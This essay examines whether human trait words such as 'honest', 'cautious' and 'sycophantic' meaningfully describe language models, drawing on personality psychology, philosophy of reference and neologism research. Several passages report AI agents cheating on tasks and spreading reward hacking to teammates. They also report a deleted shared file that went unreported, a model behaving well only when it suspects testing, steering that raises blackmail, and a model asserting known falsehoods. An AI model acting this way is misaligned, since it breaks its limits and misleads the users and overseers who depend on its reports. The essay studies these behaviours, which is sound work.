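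Each pattern appears in 40 scenarios for each of four kinds of task: the model chooses for itself, advises a user about everyday life, advises a user about how to do a piece of work, or does the work. A model's profile is a list of 20 rates, such as how often it picks the organised option or the obedient one.

The profiles were highly repeatable within one kind of task. When Liu and colleagues split the scenarios in half, the profiles from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.933. The average fell to 0.76 between different kinds of task, and individual comparisons ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. The two kinds of advice were the most alike, at 0.89. A model's choices for itself matched its behavior in tasks less closely, at 0.63.

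Noise from having too few scenarios can't explain the fall from 0.933 to 0.76, because the same noise was present when the researchers compared halves. The models do behave differently when the kind of task changes. But a correlation of 0.76 means that much of their behavior carries over, and it is high compared with the correlations that troubled Mischel.

That comparison is misleading. Hartshorne and May asked whether the children who cheated most on one test also cheated most on another. Liu and colleagues' correlations are across 20 patterns within a single model, so they would be high even if every model had the same profile. If all models avoided ethical risks and were modest on every task, each model's profile would be very consistent, but calling one of them modest would not distinguish it from the rest.

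The size of the shifts on single patterns is more useful for judging a trait word. On average, the highest and lowest of a model's four rates for one pattern were 23.4 percentage points apart. Some of that gap is noise. With 40 scenarios per rate, the highest and lowest would differ by about 16 points by chance if the true rate were always 50%. The rest is large enough to matter. If a model chose the cautious option in 55% of the situations where it advises someone and 75% of those where it does the job itself, calling it "cautious" would leave out something a user would want to know.

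An unqualified trait word implies more consistency than the evidence supports. "Cautious when giving advice" is a safer description, and it probably extends from advice about daily life to advice about work. Chatting with a model is much weaker evidence of how it will behave as an agent, with files to edit and commands to run. Mischel came to a similar view of people. In the 1990s, he and Yuichi Shoda argued that much of personality consists of stable "if … then" patterns. For example, one child is reliably aggressive when other children tease him, and another when an adult tells him off. The word "aggressive" describes both children, who may be equally aggressive on average, but a teacher who wants to prevent fights needs to know what provokes each one.

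Liu and colleagues also gave the models the human questionnaires from which they had taken the 20 patterns. The models' self-reports differed from their behaviour by an average of 22.7 points. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, averaging 47.5 points, and models often reported being more impulsive than they were in the scenarios.

### Sorting models by how often they cheat

Differences between models can be far larger than shifts within one model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test that measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheats while working as an agent on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of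 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

People can usefully sort these models with a word such as "cheats" without knowing anything about their features. Someone choosing an agent to run unsupervised has a strong reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the gap is so wide that the word would help predict even a single run. The word is less useful for models in the middle of the table. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not differ much from Gemini 4 Neon. The word also has to apply to a particular version of a model, because Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times as often as its successor, and the two Gemini models are even further apart.

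An overall rate doesn't show whether a model cheats consistently across scenarios. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a Google model, scored 18.6%. It would have the same average if it cheated in roughly one run in five of every scenario, or if it cheated every time in four scenarios, about two times out of three in a fifth scenario, and never in the other 20. In the second case, "this model sometimes cheats" would be true but unhelpful, while a description of the five scenarios would predict its behaviour almost perfectly.

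A very low or very high average limits how much a model's cheating rate can vary between scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates in the 25 scenarios average 0.8%, so they add up to 20%, and it can't have cheated in more than about 20% of the runs of any scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 62.8%, so it must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25. For these two models, the overall rate is evidence of some consistency, at least across the scenarios Gray Swan chose.

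Gray Swan also uses "cheating" broadly, to cover tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. We might call a colleague who did that careless or high-handed before we called him a cheat. Even broader words, such as "safe", predict behavior less well. The newest Gemini models cheat more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but Faisal reports that they were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were reading. The two tests would therefore give a buyer different answers about which model is safest.

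The test scenarios also leave out situations that can greatly change the result. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% did so even after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

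A developer who had tested these models one at a time could truthfully have called them honest workers, but would have been badly wrong about how they behave in a team. More testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because Epstein's averaging removes chance differences between occasions but can't correct for a class of situations that nobody sampled.

When people follow a bad example, we usually say they are honest but easily led, not that "honest" means nothing. Vaid's agents are unusual in how strongly they depend on the example. The effect also lasted. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. An agent's tendency to cheat can therefore change during a single project, which makes it less like a character trait than the tracker's single figure might suggest.

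### Whether interpretability should start from behaviour

If conduct depends this heavily on the situation, we may not learn much about a model's character from a feature found in one narrow set of texts. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, make a general argument of this kind about beliefs, desires and intentions, and it applies at least as well to traits.

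Researchers often look for a mental state such as belief in a model by listing what that state is supposed to do, searching the activations for something that fits the list, and concluding that they have found the state. Friedman and Duede object that several different states can fit the same list. A defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan her case around it, without believing it. If a language model had both kinds of state, a direction in its activations that separates what it treats as true from what it treats as false could fail to distinguish them. Philosophers tell belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. The lawyer's acceptance ends when she leaves the court or the stakes change, while a belief stays the same until she gets new evidence. To find out which state a model has, researchers would have to observe its behaviour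 across many settings.

Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field, and shift its frequency when a neighbour's field interferes. Biologists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, and that prey produces much more localised ones. When they tried localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. They could not have known what to look for inside the fish without knowing what the fish was doing.

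For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training and standing instructions, the user's prompts, the available tools, and the length and content of the earlier conversation. They also want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. For example, a test of whether a model is free of sycophancy could have an upset user repeat a false claim for an hour, or let the model read several documents that support the claim before it answers. Asking a few polite factual questions would not be severe enough.

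This seems right for traits, since nothing in a model's activations could be the feature for sycophancy unless somebody had first established that the model behaves sycophantically. In most experiments on trait features, researchers already do this in part, choosing their examples by behaviour and checking their directions by steering. The usual shortcoming is that they test too few kinds of situations. For instance, a feature for conscientiousness that they test only by asking the model for advice may have little influence on how carefully the model edits a file.

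The best objection is that behaviour alone can't distinguish causes that have the same effects in every test but different effects later. Imagine two models that never cheat in 10,000 test runs. One has no tendency to cheat, and the other refrains whenever something suggests that it is being tested. The word "honest" fits both equally well until the second model reaches a setting that doesn't look like a test. In principle, more varied behavioural tests could expose the difference, but someone would have to think of the right variation, and a model that is good at recognising tests might recognise that one too. Researchers who can see inside the models could instead look for a feature that is active when a model is being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model starts cheating.

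Liu and colleagues' steering results show that the same choice can have different causes. They computed two directions for each pattern of behaviour, one from the reasoning that might lead a model to choose an option and one from the final answers. Both could push a model towards the intended option. But the direction taken from answers often worked by making the model dismissive or uninterested, so that it picked the adaptable, unplanned option out of something more like laziness. The researchers couldn't have detected this from how often the model chose that option. They checked for such side effects in the models' longer written answers, which are also behavioural evidence. Choice rates alone can therefore mislead, but it remains unclear how much a measure that included written answers would miss.

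Friedman and Duede can accept most of this, because they want to combine internal methods with behavioural testing. They also acknowledge that their approach is limited, because good behaviour in one context doesn't show that a model will behave well in another, so they think research should proceed step by step. But people use trait words mainly to draw that kind of conclusion. A company that calls a model honest after testing it is predicting how the model will behave with future customers, whose requests nobody has tried yet. Knowing why the model behaved well would give the company a better reason for that prediction than more passed tests in familiar settings would.

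Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test. That is a good reason to trust them equally to work alone on similar tasks, but a much weaker reason to trust them equally in a workspace shared by hundreds of agents. The two models could cheat at the same rate for different reasons and respond quite differently to the first teammate that cheats.

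## Revising the vocabulary for models

If two models cheat equally often for different reasons, we may want two words instead of one. Adopting them would revise our vocabulary without denying that either model cheats. Elimination goes further, because it implies that the old word never described anything in the models. Revision and elimination are easy to confuse because either can change how people use a word.

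### Losing a word and losing a thing

Doctors used to diagnose "consumption" and now call the same disease tuberculosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a case where scientists dropped a word that had referred to something real.

In 1974 the philosopher Steven Savitt distinguished conservative from radical changes of theory. In a conservative change, the things that the old theory described survive in the new one, though scientists may describe them very differently. Physicists identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation and gave up much of what people had believed about it, but they never concluded that light did not exist. In a radical change, the things that the old theory described are absent from the new one. People once explained some strange behaviour by demons, and nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome is enough like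 a demon to be called one.

Many changes fall somewhere between these two. Atoms were supposed to be indivisible, for instance, and physicists kept the word after splitting them.

"Sycophantic" seems closer to "atom" than to "demon". Suppose people believed that sycophantic models endorse users' false claims and praise users too much, and that a single inner tendency produces both. The separate directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues found count against only the last of these beliefs. They show that sycophancy in these models is at least two things. To conclude that sycophancy doesn't exist, as people did with demons, researchers would have to discover something much more surprising, such as that models had agreed with mistaken users only because they shared the mistakes, and that the praise had been deserved.

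### Whether "sycophantic" still refers to anything

That verdict relies on a judgement about when a word still refers to something, and Stich thinks such judgements are less secure than they seem. An eliminativist typically argues that many of folk psychology's claims about beliefs are false, and concludes that there are no beliefs. The conclusion doesn't follow without a theory of reference, an account of what connects a word to things in the world.

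On the description theory, a word refers to whatever fits all or nearly all of the descriptions people associate with it. A strict version makes elimination too easy, because every theory we now accept probably contains a few mistakes, and by this standard hardly anything we believe in would exist.

On the causal-historical theory, a word refers to whatever people attached it to when they introduced it, however wrong their later beliefs about it are. In Stich's example, the biblical story of Jonah grew out of increasingly tall tales about an ordinary man, while someone else, whom nobody wrote about, really did survive three days inside a great fish. The description theory implies that "Jonah" refers to the survivor, but intuitively it refers to the man behind the tales. However, the causal-historical theory makes elimination too hard. If a word can keep its reference through any amount of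 error, we could say that phlogiston exists and is what we now call oxygen, and that earlier chemists were just wrong about a lot of it.

In 1990 Stich and his co-authors suggested that the right theory lay somewhere between these two. A year later he had come to think that there was no right theory for such cases. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions. Stich proposes an experiment in which people imagine the claims of a theory they accept failing one after another, and ask at each step whether its central term still refers to anything. He reports that most people lose any clear sense of the answer once the theory is seriously mistaken, which leaves no clear intuitions to test a theory of reference against in such cases.

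On any description theory that tolerates a few errors, "sycophantic" still refers to something, because models do endorse false claims and praise people too much. The causal-historical theory creates more of a problem. English speakers had long used the word for people who flatter others to gain an advantage. If it refers to whatever causes that conduct in people, then a model that wants no advantage isn't sycophantic, however much it flatters. But researchers have since applied the word to models by describing what the models do, without mentioning any wish for advantage. That looks like introducing the word in a new sense, so one revision may already have happened without anyone announcing it. Words that depend more on a motive, such as "manipulative", are more vulnerable to the problem the causal-historical theory creates.

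Stich also doubts that the answer would matter much. Words can be linked to things in many ways, and the one we call "reference" stands out only because it matches our intuitions. Under a slightly different scheme, "believes" may refer to something even if it refers to nothing under ours. That seems right about close cases, though it gives little support to the claim that "demon" refers to something. In close cases, it is more useful to ask what researchers and users could do with the old word and with its possible replacements.

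### Eliminative materialism as advice

In *Method Before Ontology*, Tümkaya (2026) argues that this practical question was the point of eliminative materialism from the start. The paper replies to William Ramsey, who co-wrote the 1990 paper on networks and later wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on eliminative materialism. Ramsey treats it as a claim about what does not exist. Tümkaya reads its founders as mainly giving advice on how to revise, replace or retire psychological terms when a successful science gives reason to. On this reading, any claim about what exists comes later and depends on how the science turns out.

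There is fairly good historical evidence that philosophers have not drawn a sharp line between eliminating mental terms and revising them. In 1960, W. V. Quine saw no real difference between explaining mental states as bodily states and dropping them in favour of bodily states. Richard Rorty compared sensations to demons. We say that demons never existed, but that sensations may turn out to be brain processes. Rorty thought this difference had more to do with how we react to the two changes than with the changes themselves. The name "eliminative materialism" came from a critic, James Cornman, and the Churchlands have preferred "revisionary materialism".

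If Tümkaya is right, someone who wants to eliminate "sycophantic" and someone who wants to divide it have much the same work to do, which is to compare vocabularies and see which one serves researchers better. Tümkaya adds that flaws in the old vocabulary aren't enough to justify a change, and that trying an alternative becomes reasonable when one appears that is likely to prove superior.

Ramsey's distinction is still worth keeping when researchers talk to the public. A user who reads that scientists have eliminated sycophancy as a category might conclude that chatbots don't flatter people. Whether a sentence is true is a separate question from whether its words are useful for research, and a report on a model should make clear which question it addresses.

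### Memory, emotion and concept

Psychologists have divided several everyday categories, with different effects on the everyday words. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from the brain of Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form hardly any new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he didn't remember trying the task before. Results like this led psychologists to separate memory for events from memory for skills, and in 1972 Endel Tulving separated memory for events from knowledge of facts.

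Nobody proposed that people have no memory, and scientists and everyone else kept using the word. It is still useful because a patient can complain about her memory, and a doctor can record the complaint, before anyone knows which kind of memory has failed. Similarly, a user who notices that a model keeps telling her what she wants to hear could call it "sycophantic" before anyone knows which kind of sycophancy it is.

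In 1997, Griffiths argued that psychologists should go further with "emotion" and drop it as a scientific category. Nearly thirty years later, researchers still use the word and have extended it to language models. This doesn't prove Griffiths wrong, since scientists can keep a bad category out of habit. But it does suggest that a good argument for dividing a category is often not enough to displace a convenient word.

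Edouard Machery made a similar case in 2009 about the word "concept", which psychologists use for at least three kinds of stored information. Someone's concept of a dog might be a summary of what dogs are typically like (a prototype), a set of memories of particular dogs (exemplars), or a body of beliefs about why dogs are as they are (a theory). Machery argues that psychologists would do better to use those three terms instead of "concept". This change would affect the public very little, because hardly anyone outside psychology and philosophy needs a general theory of concepts.

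### When to divide a word

These cases suggest dividing a word when the things it covers have different causes, effects and remedies. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. In type 2, the body responds poorly to insulin and gradually fails to make enough. People with type 1 need insulin to survive, while many people with type 2 can manage with diet, exercise and other drugs. But both types raise blood sugar and can damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves in the same ways, so doctors kept the general word and numbered the types. When the parts of a category differ in cause and remedy but share important effects, subdividing the word seems better than dropping it.

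Flattery and false agreement also differ in effect, since false agreement leaves a user with a wrong answer and flattery leaves her with too high an opinion of her business plan. They need different remedies when a developer steers the finished model, because changing one behaviour can leave the other almost unchanged. But if both behaviours arise because training rewards answers that please users, changing the rewards could reduce both at once. Developers who steer the model and developers who train it would then reach different conclusions under the same rule.

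That is the main objection to the rule, since it implies that the right division depends on the purpose. Godman and Bellander explain in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology* that personality psychology has the same problem. They imagine a survey which finds that people with busier social lives give more compliments, with a correlation of 0.6. Every person in the survey might still give fewer compliments in a busier week, because socialising is tiring. The correlation would then be positive between people but negative within each person. Psychologists derive the Big Five from differences between people, so the five traits may be good for predicting who will vote for whom without describing anything within an individual voter. Godman and Bellander think psychologists face a dilemma between keeping categories that predict well and insisting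 on categories that describe something within a person.

The same goes for models. If the models that flatter most also endorse the most false claims, a company choosing among twenty of them could reasonably use a single score for sycophancy. An engineer repairing one of them might still need separate words for flattery and for endorsing false claims.

The choice is not arbitrary despite this objection, because once we fix a purpose, we can use evidence to decide which division serves it. The engineer would be wrong to use the buyer's single score. The philosopher Ingo Brigandt takes a similar view of "gene". He argues that the word's reference changed as biologists' aims changed, and that biologists could rationally keep the word throughout. Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers recommend dropping a fragmented term only where it leads to misunderstanding. With models, misunderstanding is most likely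 when engineers pass a claim to buyers, for example when a developer has reduced only praise but reports a reduction in sycophancy.

### Adding a qualifier

The simplest revision is to add a word. A buyer who reads "sycophantic praise" knows which behaviour the engineer measured, and anyone who knows both words can understand the phrase.

The word "functional" in "functional emotion" removes the normal implication that the model feels anything, whereas "praise" in "sycophantic praise" only narrows the claim to one sort of conduct. Readers therefore have to know what "functional" removes. Careless shortening is also more misleading here. Shortening "sycophantic praise" to "sycophancy" makes the claim vaguer, but it stays true on its ordinary meaning. Dropping "functional" turns a claim about what influences the model's behaviour into the much more contentious claim that the model has feelings.

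A qualifier can also state a condition, as in "cautious when giving advice". This suits behaviour that varies with the situation. But if a word needs a long list of conditions before it predicts anything, describing the behaviour directly would be better.

### Inventing a word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing new words, or neologisms. Their premise is that people and machines sort the world differently, so familiar words mislead us about what a machine has learned. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit tracks what we mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine",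 as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet worked out.

"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" argues that a good new word has a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific to reuse, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. "Doomscroll" falls between them and has caught on. By this standard, very few of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet deserve their own word, since most are probably too narrow to come up in conversation.

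To teach a model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add one token to its vocabulary and train only that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. The training data consist of requests that contain the new word, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

In one experiment, researchers asked Gemma, a Google model, to ensure that its answers were 400 to 600 words long, or 600 to 1,000. None of its answers to the test requests had the right length. When the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word they had trained, many more answers did.

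In another experiment they trained a word to make a model's answers more varied, and tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone who guesses at random has a 69% chance of hitting a given number within ten guesses:

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7. A model that guesses only those two can never find the other seven numbers, so its chance of success is at most 2/9, or about 22%, however often it tries. Gemma's chance was about 20% after 100 guesses. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied far more and its chance of success rose sharply.

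These experiments show that a new word can control a model well. They are weak evidence that our existing vocabulary can't describe models, because length and variety are ordinary human ideas that the researchers had in mind from the start. Another experiment is more relevant because the concept came from the model. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word, a machine version of "good", on the answers it scored highest. "Extremely good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5, and "extremely not good" ones averaged 3.2. But the researchers could easily describe in English what they learned from the word. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe, the "extremely good" answer was effusive, and the "extremely not good" one was a refusal.

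### Whether English would have been enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider the objection that we already have all the words we need, since a long enough description can express any idea. They reply that without the word "house", we couldn't manage by describing a house every time, and we would also lose combinations such as "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin abbreviations for things English can already describe, but it doesn't show that people have misunderstood models.

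A later study allows a more direct comparison. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma 3 4B new words for seven properties of answers, including flattery. They asked Gemma about each word's meaning and had a stronger model condense Gemma's replies into an English description, which they then used in place of the new word. They also tried single words that Gemma offered as synonyms. The table shows how far each method moved Gemma from its ordinary answers (0%) toward the training examples (100%).

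| Property | New word | English description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

For flattery, a description in ordinary English worked about as well as the new word. That isn't surprising, because the researchers had made the training examples by asking another model to flatter the user, so the new word stood for an idea that English already had a word for. These experiments don't include a harder test, which would start from a feature that nobody can describe well and measure whether a new word for it helps people predict what the model does.

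The synonyms are a better reason to be wary of familiar words. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they then asked it for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been exposed to the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms. If "lack" can mean something like "brief" to two models, then "careful" in a model's description of itself may not mean what a person would mean by it.

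Other researchers have tested new words mainly as tools for training and control. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that new words changed a model's behaviour more effectively than a common method of retraining it on the same data. When they asked the model what a new word meant, it occasionally made up words of its own.

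A word without old associations is not always better, even for training a model. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used a new word to label unsafe behaviour in training, hoping that the behaviour would not appear without the label. They chose a new word because it had no earlier meaning to interfere. But a new word also evokes nothing until the model learns its meaning, and their method did no better than labels in plain English. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, had more success with a different way of training the word, which worked for reward hacking but failed for sycophancy and harassment.

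### Naming a direction for what it does

Researchers could name a direction after its function, so that the new name means something from the start. One proposal from 2026 would do this for some emotion vectors in Claude, because steering towards "desperate" makes the model more likto cheat or blackmail, yet its reasoning can stay orderly, whereas desperate people often think badly. The proposal would keep "desperate" for cases where the model represents a character's feelings, and use "protenus", from the Latin for moving forward, where the same vector drives the model towards a goal under tight constraints. The "calm" vector, which seems to hold back extreme behaviour, might become "inhibitor".

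The proposal corrects a weakness in current labels, which mostly leave out what a direction does. But a name based on function depends on a theory of that function, which may be wrong. Adding "calm" also made Claude more sycophantic, which nobody would expect of an "inhibitor", and it had no clear effect on blackmail in Gemma 4, so the name might not carry over to another model. Giving one vector two names also suggests that it works in two different ways, which nobody has shown.

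The name "Protenus" avoids misleading people mainly because it conveys nothing about the vector. A plain phrase such as "makes cheating more likely on impossible tasks" would describe the vector's function better, and researchers could correct it as they learned more. The phrase is too long for everyday use, but most people will never need a name for this vector.

### What the choice of words costs

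Trait words carry a moral judgement along with a prediction, and journalists, judges and legislators already understand them. If a company says that its new model is dishonest, customers know that they shouldn't rely on what it tells them and that somebody ought to fix it. They wouldn't know whether to be pleased if the company said that the model scores high on protenus. A technical name removes the judgement, which may benefit the company. For example, "prioritises consistency with user beliefs" makes sycophancy sound like a design choice rather than a fault.

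When we apply human trait words to models, we bring along expectations drawn from people. We expect an honest person to stay honest when her colleagues cheat, suspect that a flatterer wants something, and hope that someone who feels guilty will own up. Any of these expectations may be wrong for a model that the word otherwise fits, and users have no reason to suspect this unless told.

Anthropic's system cards, which report on its testing of new models, have mostly kept the old words and qualified them. According to *Section 5*, a set of notes on the welfare assessment in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used probes for emotion concepts to track "functional emotions" that influence the model's behaviour. The feature labels use the old words with less qualification. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, describes an automated search for training transcripts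 in which certain features were unusually active. Feature 96697, "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

That label helps a reviewer find episodes of rule-breaking among many transcripts. But it could mislead a reader into thinking that the model felt guilty, or that guilt would stop it from going ahead. The number has none of these associations and identifies the feature exactly, much as a neologism would. But it is meaningful only within one dictionary, so it can't replace the label in discussions of more than one model.

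The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model's overall conduct more carefully. Anthropic calls the model "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", explaining that it more often follows system prompt instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. This description keeps the moral force of "honest" while specifying when the problem arises, which models Anthropic compared, and what the model does. It still depends on another everyday word, "knows", though researchers can give that word a testable meaning too, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did.
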